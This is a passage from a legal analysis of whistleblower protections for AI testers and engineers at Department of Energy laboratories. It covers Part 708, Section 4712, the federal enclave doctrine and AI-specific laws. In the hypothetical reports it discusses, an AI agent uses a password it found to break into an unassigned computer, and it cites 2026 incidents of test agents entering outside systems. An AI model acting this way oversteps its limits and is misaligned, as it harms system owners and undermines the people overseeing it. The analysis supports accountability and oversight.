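In the version of the agreement that pays by milestone, the articles list laws that recipients must obey, including discrimination laws and the Occupational Safety and Health Act, but mention neither Part 708 nor Section 4712. The omission cannot remove a statutory right, but a company lawyer who used the agreement as a checklist could easily miss both provisions.

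The same articles do protect some reporting. They repeat the federal ban on confidentiality terms that block reports of waste, fraud or abuse, and they require a notice about whistleblower rights like the one in Standard Form 312. Neither provision gives an employee a remedy if her employer dismisses her.

The department also has some control over who works on a project. The recipient must send it a list of project staff every year. If a security review finds a risk, the department can require the recipient to remove a particular person from the project, and the agreement allows no appeal of the review decision. The review is meant to detect foreign influence, and there is no evidence that the department uses it against critics. But a company employee removed this way has fewer rights than a laboratory employee who loses a clearance, because the laboratory employee can ask for a hearing.

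The Department of Energy based the Bridge Agreement on the federal law that authorises CRADAs. The company and the laboratory's operator exchange no money, which makes it hard to call the company a seller. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The operator can also stop some or all of the company's activities at the laboratory if the company breaks safety, security or environmental rules.

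The data agreement sets fairly detailed AI safety duties. Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the parties must assess its safety and red-team it, which means having testers try to make it misbehave. They must also keep training and test logs good enough for safety audits, and tell each other about security incidents affecting their models and data. The organisations owe these duties to each other, so the duties do not protect the job of an engineer who discovers that her company skipped a test.

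The funding agreement is for unclassified research and gives the recipient no access to classified information. Classified work, including any work by a company engineer on a classified network, needs a different agreement.

### Borrowed staff, shared posts and outside testers

A company may second an engineer to a laboratory for a year, which means lending her to the laboratory while still paying her. The company normally remains her employer, but if a laboratory manager sets her hours, assigns her tasks and writes her appraisal, she could argue that the operator employs her too. Part 708 covers "a person employed by a contractor" without defining "employed". If OHA accepted her argument, she could bring a claim against the operator. A written secondment agreement that names the employer responsible for each kind of decision would avoid much of this dispute.

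A Livermore scientist seconded to an AI company is in a better position, because the laboratory's operator still employs her. If the operator demotes her after she makes a protected disclosure to the field office, she can file a complaint under Part 708. If the AI company sends her back early, she has no complaint against the operator unless it also punishes her.

Someone with a joint appointment has two employers, such as a university and a laboratory, and would have to treat each job separately. Part 708 can apply if the laboratory ends its half of the appointment, but if the university cuts her pay, her protection depends on the university's own contracts and grants.

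Outside evaluators may have better protection than the developers whose models they test. If Livermore's operator pays a small firm to test a model on site, the firm is a subcontractor and its employees can use Part 708. If the AI company hires the firm instead, the testers' coverage depends partly on that company's arrangement with the laboratory. If the company has only a memorandum with the laboratory, the firm has no subcontract under a department contract.

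A self-employed tester who sells her services to a laboratory may not be anyone's employee. Section 4712 also covers personal services contractors, but she may not count as one if her contract is with the laboratory's operator rather than a federal agency. A laboratory that wants candid results from individual experts could put them on a subcontractor's payroll as employees for the length of the test.

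### A company engineer on Livermore's classified network

Suppose an engineer lives in California and works for an AI company that has a subcontract with the operator of the Livermore laboratory. She spends two days a week at the company's office and three on a classified network at the laboratory. She reports that someone committed fraud by falsifying test results that the laboratory later relied on.

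Three organisations can harm her career:

- Her employer can dismiss her or move her to worse work. Part 708 and Section 4712 both cover this.
- Livermore's operator can end her access to the site or ask her company to send someone else. She has no Part 708 claim against the operator unless it counts as her employer too.
- The Energy Department can suspend her clearance. She would have to challenge that through the clearance process.

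An AI company that dismissed an employee at the laboratory operator's request might blame the operator. In the Tamosaitis case, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected that kind of excuse under Section 211. The same reasoning would fit Part 708, but the court was not interpreting that rule.

She also has to be careful about whom she tells. Part 708 protects disclosures to an employer, but her supervisor at the company's office may have no clearance. If she gives him classified details, she could lose her claim under the rule's exclusion for improper disclosures, and possibly her clearance too. She could tell him she has a concern about the project without describing it. It would be safer to give the details to a cleared official at the department's Livermore field office, or to a cleared manager at the laboratory's operator, since Part 708 also protects disclosures to a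 contractor higher in the chain.

If her employer retaliates, she can complain to the field office or to the department's inspector general. She could also sue under California law, but that would rule out a Part 708 complaint about the same facts.

If the company had only a memorandum of understanding, the laboratory would probably also require an agreement on access and security before giving the company's employee access to a classified network. Unless that agreement made the company a seller, she could not use Part 708. She could use Section 4712 only if the company had another federal contract or grant and a judge accepted the broader reading of the statute.

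She could still report the falsified results to the inspector general. If the test concerned safety and she was working on a departmental project, she could also file a Differing Professional Opinion. Neither would get her job back, so for that she would probably have to rely on California law. Whether that law protects her at Livermore depends partly on the legal status of the land.

### When state employment law stops at the gate

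Some federal land is a federal enclave, where only the federal government can make new law. Land usually becomes an enclave when the federal government acquires it with the state legislature's consent. State laws in force at that time generally continue to apply, but later ones do not unless Congress adopts them.

Federal ownership alone does not make land an enclave. Since February 1940, an agency has had to formally accept jurisdiction. Unless it does, courts must presume the federal government has none, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 664 Territorial Jurisdiction*.

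The doctrine has clearly affected Sandia, whose main site is on Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Jimmie Allison, who worked for a contractor on the base, said he lost his job for reporting fraud. The Tenth Circuit (2012) rejected his state-law claims because they relied on legal theories that emerged after Kirtland became an enclave in 1954. A later federal ruling in a case against Sandia, on Justia, cited the same principle.

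In *Kennicott et al v. Sandia Corporation*, three women on Sandia's technical staff sued over pay, promotions and performance reviews. They argued that the federal enclave doctrine did not bar their state-law claims because some of the personnel offices were outside the base. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, held that the doctrine applies to people who work on the enclave, wherever their employer makes its decisions. He also thought it would apply to someone who works elsewhere if the employer makes the decision on the enclave. He dismissed the women's claims under two New Mexico laws, but not their federal discrimination claim, which the doctrine did not affect.

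If other courts follow that ruling, an AI company in San Francisco could use the doctrine against an engineer it sends to Kirtland. She would keep any federal claims, so whether Section 4712 covers her would matter even more.

Sandia's operator has tried to extend the doctrine beyond the enclave. In January 2019 it fired a scientist named Oakes from a group in Carlsbad, New Mexico, that supported an underground nuclear waste site. Oakes said he was fired for raising safety questions. The operator wanted a federal court to hear the case, partly because the Carlsbad group communicated regularly with Sandia's headquarters on the enclave, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Honeywell Sandia prime says fired scientist’s suit belongs in federal court*. Oakes asked for the case to return to state court. If regular contact with headquarters were enough for the doctrine to apply, a remote Sandia engineer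 could lose state protections without ever visiting the base.

The jurisdictional boundaries at Kirtland are also complicated. In 1954 Congress offered to return jurisdiction over one parcel inside the old Sandia Base to New Mexico, subject to the state's acceptance, according to a note reproduced by CustomsMobile. More recently, the New Mexico Legislature's *HJR 11* approved shared state and federal jurisdiction over another parcel on the base. The rules that cover an employee may therefore depend on where on the site she works as well as on her contract.

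Company staff have a better chance of using state law at Livermore, because the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-206* (1961) returned exclusive jurisdiction over land within the site to California. The law covers only land within the boundaries it describes, all in Alameda County, so a lawyer should check that a particular building is inside them.

California courts have also decided Livermore employment disputes under state law. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court dismissed a suit by two former employees who said they had lost their jobs for raising safety concerns about the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser. The court read California's whistleblower law as barring the suit because the University of California had already considered their complaint, according to Physics Today's *State supreme court dismisses LLNL whisteblower lawsuit* (2008). In a 2013 wrongful termination case, an Alameda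 County jury awarded $2.7 million to five people whom the laboratory had laid off in 2008. Another jury rejected their age discrimination claims, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Jury Rejects Age Discrimination Claims of Laid Off LLNL Employees* (2014).

The engineer in the example can therefore probably use California law, and her two days a week at the company's office strengthen her case. The answer could differ elsewhere in the state. A federal judge dismissed a former Bechtel worker's claims under California's workplace safety law because he had worked on an enclave at the San Onofre nuclear plant, according to the opinion on Cetient. Lockheed Martin raised the same defence against a whistleblower at Vandenberg, then an air force base, in Justia's *Taylor v. Lockheed Martin Corp* (2000). But the California Attorney General's *Jurisdictional Status of Fort Irwin National Training Center*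 (2024) concludes that this large army site is not an enclave, because California did not give up exclusive jurisdiction over it.

The position at Los Alamos is harder to establish. A New Mexico Supreme Court opinion, available on NMOneSource, describes an area of about 580 acres within the project that the government acquired in two ways. About 173 of those acres came from Mexico under an 1848 treaty, before New Mexico became a state. A committee of the 81st Congress (1949–1951) later reported on a bill to return jurisdiction over the Los Alamos project to the state. The Monthly Catalog entry, *Retrocede to Mexico exclusive jurisdiction held by United States over lands*, misprints New Mexico as "Mexico". Before relying on state law at Los Alamos, an employee would need to check whether that bill became law and whether it covers her workplace.

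The doctrine can affect civilian laboratories too. According to Littler's *Federal enclave doctrine potentially powerful defense state employment laws*, a federal court held that New York's discrimination laws did not apply at Brookhaven National Laboratory because the land became an enclave in 1933, before the state passed those laws. By the same reasoning, a state's new AI whistleblower law would not apply in an enclave that predates it unless Congress adopted the law there.

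## Would a warning about an AI system be protected?

An employee covered by Part 708, Section 211 and Section 4712 has a claim only if her warning fits their wording, and none of the three mentions AI. A laboratory tester who reports that someone falsified a model's safety results would probably be protected under at least two of them. A tester who reports that the laboratory is developing AI too fast would probably not be protected under any of them, unless she can point to a particular danger or a broken rule.

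### What counts as a reasonable belief

Part 708 lists the kinds of information it protects but leaves most of the terms undefined. The Energy Department modelled the rule on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees, so the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) often consults cases under that Act. OHA's decision *In the Matter of Addam Pack* (2026) explains that these cases can guide the office but do not bind it.

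Addam Pack was a safety manager for Kiewit Nuclear Solutions, a construction subcontractor at the Idaho National Laboratory site. After he reported safety violations and lost his job, Kiewit argued that his reports were not protected because finding such problems was part of his job. It cited older federal rulings that denied protection to warnings employees gave as part of their normal duties. The judge refused to follow those rulings because Congress had overturned them in 2012 and Kiewit could not cite any OHA decision that applied such a limit. AI testers need this protection more than most employees because a laboratory hires them to find faults.

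OHA asks whether a reasonable person in the employee's position, with her experience, could believe that her information met the rule's test. She does not need to be right, be certain, or name the rule that someone broke, and her motive does not matter. Federal courts ask a similar question about a disinterested observer who knows the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out.

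An employee's expertise can count for or against her. The judge in *In the Matter of Micheal Daniel Ramirez* (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026) held that a highly trained radiation technician at Los Alamos should have known that a procedure did not require what he claimed. By the same reasoning, an experienced AI tester who mistook an ordinary software fault for deliberate deception would have a weaker claim to protection than a chemist who made the same mistake.

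### Teresa Chambers and the missing patrols

The leading case on warnings about dangers to the public concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. In late 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional aide that her force was too small to keep people safe. The Department of the Interior removed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, rejected her whistleblower claim because it considered the matter a policy question on which reasonable people might differ.

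A federal appeals court held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (Prost and Mayer, 2008) that the board had used the wrong test. It had applied the test for gross mismanagement, under which a lawful policy counts only if reasonable people could not debate that it is a mistake. Danger has its own test. An employee who disagrees with a policy may also reveal a danger that the policy creates, and the law can protect that part of her warning. The court named three factors:

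- how likely the harm is
- how soon it may happen
- how serious the consequences would be

Whether a danger is "specific" depends partly on how likely the harm is and when it might occur, and whether it is "substantial" depends partly on the consequences. In an example the court took from a 1978 Senate report, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who says a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who says the agency is not doing enough for the environment is not. Judge Prost sent the case back to the board, while Judge Mayer, dissenting in part, thought the board had already considered the danger properly.

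When the case returned to the court two years later, Dyk (2010), in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, held that the law protected her statement that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway and that two officers were often on patrol there instead of the recommended four. The harm had already happened, and she had identified a cause. Her remark that she had asked for $8 million more was not protected, because a budget figure does not by itself show a danger. The board (MSPB) then ordered the agency to cancel her removal.

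Chambers could claim whistleblower protection for a statement to a newspaper because she was a federal employee, but Part 708 would not protect a laboratory employee for making such a statement.

Dyk also lists earlier successful claims. A body armour designer had warned that real mines were far more powerful than those he had been told to design for. An employee involved in transporting nuclear weapons had objected to a plan to put staff without the right education and experience in charge of safety. The transport case is the closest to a complaint about AI safety staffing, though the court decided only that the employee's allegations were detailed enough for the board to hear.

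"Abuse of authority" is harder to apply. Section 4712 defines it as an arbitrary and capricious use of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or the successful performance of a contract or grant, while Part 708 does not define it. In the case of James Doyle, the Los Alamos analyst, OHA found no abuse because classifying documents was the official's job. A manager who overrules a tester on a matter within his powers is therefore probably not abusing his authority, even if he is wrong, but he might be if he cancels a test to protect his own bonus.

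### Why a broken rule is easier to prove

Pack's case shows how much a binding rule can help. He found no records that workers had passed the required respirator fit tests or medical checks. He also measured average noise above 85 decibels, the level at which he believed Kiewit had to run a hearing protection programme. He began reporting these problems in November 2024, and Kiewit dismissed him in April 2025, citing a lack of work.

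The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) ruled for Pack in May 2026, in an initial decision that either side could appeal. The department's worker safety rule, Part 851, makes the noise and respirator standards binding on contractors. The judge held that failing to comply with a whole component of such a scheme could be a substantial violation, so Pack did not have to show that anyone was likely to lose their hearing. In an earlier case, OHA had found that even one missed background check was a substantial violation.

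It was unclear whether the noise limit applied before or after allowing for ear protection. Pack still won because his reading was reasonable, but that kind of debate can defeat a claim under the gross mismanagement test.

Ramirez relied partly on a department standard under which managers "should" ensure that production targets do not compromise radiation safety. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals called the passage "general, aspirational language". The judge thought nobody with Ramirez's training could have read it as requiring a supervisor to go to a contamination incident immediately. This was a secondary reason for rejecting his complaint, because the judge did not believe Ramirez had given the main warnings he described.

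An AI policy that says developers should ensure "adequate human oversight" would probably help a tester as little as that standard helped Ramirez. A much more useful rule would forbid anyone to run an AI agent unless the network is isolated, two named people have approved the test and the laboratory keeps the logs. If the logs were missing, the tester could report a violation without first proving what the agent might have done.

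An Energy Department order binds a laboratory operator through the operator's contract. An employee who wants to rely on an order about AI would therefore need to check that it contains requirements for contractors, that her laboratory's contract includes it, and that the relevant passage uses "must" or "shall". An order addressed only to federal staff, or a guide to good practice, would be a weak basis for a claim.

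Even with a binding order, the employer could argue that it had broken only a contract, not a "law, rule, or regulation". It could make the same argument about the safety duties in the Genesis Mission's sample data agreement. The department could avoid this problem by putting its most important AI safety duties into a regulation, as it did for worker safety.

Existing regulations cover some AI hazards. The worker safety rule still applies if a laboratory lets an AI agent control a machine, and the rules on classified information still apply if a model's answer contains a secret.

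### Five reports by one tester

Suppose a tester works for Triad, which operates Los Alamos. Unless stated otherwise, none of her work is for an intelligence agency. She sends each report to the manager responsible for the model's safety and to the department official who oversees the project, using a cleared channel if necessary.

Protection depends partly on whom she tells. Ramirez told a more senior technician about one concern, but OHA held that a colleague counts as "the employer" only if that colleague is a manager or has a formal duty to receive such reports. He said his supervisor might have overheard, but he could not show it. A message in a busy team chat could fail for the same reason. Written reports are also easier to prove. The judge in Pack's case rejected two of his seven claimed disclosures because only his own account supported them.

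These are the likely results:

| Her report | Part 708 | Section 211 | Section 4712 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model took unauthorised actions during a test | Probably protected if it broke a rule or endangered someone | Only if it broke nuclear law | Probably protected if it broke a rule related to the contract or endangered the public |
| Someone falsified safety results sent to the department | Very likely protected | Only if the falsification broke nuclear law | Very likely protected |
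| A system exposed Restricted Data | Very likely protected if she reports it properly | Arguable | Very likely protected |
| An agency is using a model for unlawful surveillance | Probably protected | Not protected | Probably protected, but not for intelligence work |
| Development is going too fast to be safe | Probably not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |

### Unauthorised actions and the 2026 incidents

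Suppose the tester asks an AI agent to look for weaknesses in one computer, and the agent uses a password it found to enter another. Under the *Chambers* factors, the tester's case is stronger because the intrusion has already happened. She should explain what the second computer does and why the agent could enter it again. If it controls a building's ventilation, the intrusion could endanger employees, a danger that is enough under Part 708 but perhaps not under Section 4712. If it holds only practice files, she would do better to report a breach of a computer security rule.

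The laboratory's best reply is that testers try to provoke bad behaviour where it can do no harm, so finding a fault inside a sealed system shows that the test worked and does not necessarily reveal a danger. That reply is much weaker if managers plan to deploy the same model on a working system next week without fixing the fault.

A judge would have to decide how far a model's behaviour in a test is evidence that it would be dangerous in real use. The reactor example favours the tester, because the engineer does not have to wait for the reactor to overheat before giving a warning. But a model may act differently outside the test, so the laboratory could argue that the danger is speculative.

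In 2026 more than one AI company disclosed that agents it was testing had got into outside organisations' computer systems. These incidents make it harder to dismiss a warning about such an intrusion as science fiction. According to Dyk, successful claims have involved either actual past harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. The tester would still have to connect the incidents to her own laboratory, for instance by showing that its agent has similar abilities and that its test network has the same weakness.

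The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle to protection. An intrusion into a hospital's systems could endanger patients, but one that exposes a company's files may cause only financial loss, which is not a danger to "health or safety". Reporting the intrusion as a crime may not secure protection either, because the main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have acted intentionally.

The incidents could also strengthen a claim of gross mismanagement. If a laboratory repeated a test with a weakness that had already let another company's agent escape, it would be harder to call the decision a reasonable difference of opinion.

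### Falsified safety results

The tester's report of falsified results has the strongest claim to protection. Part 708 explicitly covers fraud, so she does not have to show that the model is dangerous. Knowingly giving a federal agency materially false information is also a crime, so Section 4712 should cover her report as evidence of a violation of law related to the contract. Section 211 would protect her only if the results were used to meet a nuclear requirement, such as a safety analysis for a plutonium building.

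The laboratory would probably say that the team had selected its results honestly. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers have to decide how many runs to make and which ones to discard. Suppose the team made 200 runs, of which 30 failed, but told the department about only 100 runs, of which five failed. The reported failure rate would be 5 percent instead of 15 percent. The omission could be fraud, or the team could have discarded the other 100 runs because of a real equipment fault.

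If the tester can easily read the team's reasons for discarding the runs, she should do so before alleging fraud. She does not need proof, but her allegation would be judged from the view of a disinterested observer who knew what was in those records. It is harder to say when selective reporting of AI tests legally becomes fraud. A written test plan that fixed the number of runs and the grounds for discarding them would give a judge something to compare the results with.

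She may also lose access to the evidence. Kiewit denied Pack access to noise reports, but the judge held that this was not in itself retaliation, partly because Pack had not claimed that it stopped him from doing his job. A tester locked out of her model's logs should therefore explain in her complaint which parts of her work she can no longer do.

### Exposed Restricted Data

If a model retrained on weapons documents showed Restricted Data to someone not cleared for it, the exposure could break the rules on protecting classified information, and that violation would be hard to call trivial. The same problem could arise if the model combined unclassified facts into a description of a weapon, because Restricted Data is secret however it comes into existence.

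The secrecy provisions for Restricted Data are part of the Atomic Energy Act, so Section 211, read literally, should protect the tester. Her employer would argue that Congress wrote Section 211 to protect nuclear safety, and could cite the appeals court decision that rejected Sanders's claim because his objection was too loosely connected to a safety concern. A court would have to decide whether a breach of secrecy is enough without a safety concern. Until one does, she would have a safer claim under Part 708 or Section 4712.

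The greatest risk is that she copies the model's answer into an ordinary email to prove her point and loses her Part 708 claim. The exclusion for deliberate misconduct in the Code of Federal Regulations could also matter. If she tricked the model into revealing the secret in an unapproved experiment, the laboratory could say she caused the breach. Written permission to run security tests would help her rebut that argument.

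It may also be unclear who broke the law, because the Atomic Energy Act's criminal offences apply to people who disclose secrets, and perhaps nobody meant the model to reveal one. The tester should therefore base her report on the laboratory's duty to protect the data, which does not depend on finding a person who leaked it.

### Unlawful surveillance

Suppose the tester learns that a law enforcement agency is using a laboratory's model to search private messages without the warrants it needs. Part 708 does not require the law-breaker to be her employer, so she could report the agency's violation. She would be safer reporting it to the Energy Department's inspector general than to an official at the agency, who may have no responsibility for overseeing an Energy Department site.

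The strongest argument against her is that the agency's lawyers approved the searches. If she has not seen their opinion, she may be missing an essential fact. In her favour, the disinterested observer knows only what she knew or could easily have learned, which may not include a secret legal opinion. But a judge might still expect her to have asked whether an authorisation existed.

OHA called Doyle's challenge to a classification decision "a debatable assertion", and an employer could say the same about a disputed reading of surveillance law. The tester would have a stronger case if a written authorisation covered 50 people and the agency had searched the messages of 500, because anyone could see that breach without settling a constitutional question.

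If the customer were an intelligence agency, she would have to rely on Part 708, which has no procedure for classified hearings. A judge might therefore have to decide whether her belief was reasonable without seeing the legal opinion the agency relied on.

### Development that is too fast

A bare statement that AI development is too fast resembles the Senate report's example of general criticism of an agency. The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Roger H. Hardwick*, an OHA appeal, confirms that Part 708 protects only the kinds of disclosure it lists, and an opinion about pace is not one of them. The statement is also unlikely to qualify as a disclosure of gross mismanagement, because informed people openly disagree about how fast AI development should go.

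The best argument for protection is that an AI disaster could be so serious that even a small chance of it should count. The *Chambers* factors give weight to the consequences, which helps to show that a danger is "substantial", but the danger must also be "specific". A warning that does not identify what might fail, where or when would probably not be specific enough, however serious the disaster might be.

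The *Chambers* rulings do not set a minimum probability for harm whose consequences would be enormous. A serious reactor accident may be unlikely in any one year, but an engineer who has found an inadequate cooling system can explain what would go wrong. Similarly, an AI researcher who could describe a particular defect and how it would lead to a disaster would have a much better case than one who offered only an estimate of the odds.

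The tester may be able to turn her opinion into a protected report by adding the facts behind it. She could write that the laboratory had cut testing from six weeks to two, that the last two versions of the model had sent unsafe pressure settings to a chemistry robot, and that managers planned to install the next version on Monday. Like Chambers's statement about the parkway, her report would describe a change and the harm that followed. If it is accurate, Part 708 should protect it even though she disagrees with the laboratory's policy.

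### Refusing to take part

The three laws protect far fewer refusals than reports. Under Part 708, the tester could refuse to start a chemistry robot with a disabled emergency stop if she reasonably feared a serious injury and her manager had refused to repair the stop. Part 708 might also protect an engineer who refused to supervise an AI agent on equipment she had never learned to operate safely.

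Part 708 generally would not protect her if she refused to sign falsified results or help with unlawful surveillance, since neither is normally a matter of health or safety. Section 211 might protect her if she refused to load Restricted Data into an unapproved system and explained why this was illegal, but it is unclear whether that law covers secrecy violations. Section 4712 would help only if the House's bill on refusals became law.

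Part 708's requirement that workers first ask their employer for a correction is hard to meet when an AI agent is already running. The rule has no exception for emergencies, even though an agent could do serious damage before the worker's manager answers. Some laboratory workers have "stop work authority", meaning permission to halt a job they think is unsafe. A laboratory could give its AI testers the same authority over agents and promise in writing not to punish anyone who uses it in good faith.

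If there is time, she should report the problem before refusing the work. Part 708 might then protect her report even if it did not protect the refusal, but her employer could still try to justify firing her for the refusal alone.

### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has its own whistleblower rules for companies that develop the largest AI models. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover much more:

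| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| Protected concern | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology |
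| Kinds of danger | Public health or safety | Public health, public safety or national security |

For a risk to be catastrophic under SB 53, a single incident would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An agent that broke into one company's files would probably not meet these criteria.

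The law's other ground, a violation of SB 53 itself, may be more useful. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company skips a test that its framework requires, an eligible employee can report the violation without proving that a catastrophe is likely. The company's own framework then works like the binding standards in Pack's case.

Few laboratory employees would benefit from SB 53. It applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so an operator that only runs a company's finished model would not be covered. A company engineer at Livermore might be protected, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

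The federal bill would help more of the people in this section's examples. It would protect reports of unlawful surveillance with AI, and its clause on security weaknesses would protect an engineer who reported that a model's weights could be stolen, even if no one had stolen them yet. It would probably not protect a general complaint about the pace of development, because it also requires a danger to be "substantial and specific".

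Someone with a classified warning would still need a cleared recipient and a secure channel. SB 53 lets employees report to California's attorney general or to federal authorities, and a cleared federal official would be the safer choice. The federal bill would let employees report to regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress. Like the bills to amend Section 4712, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.
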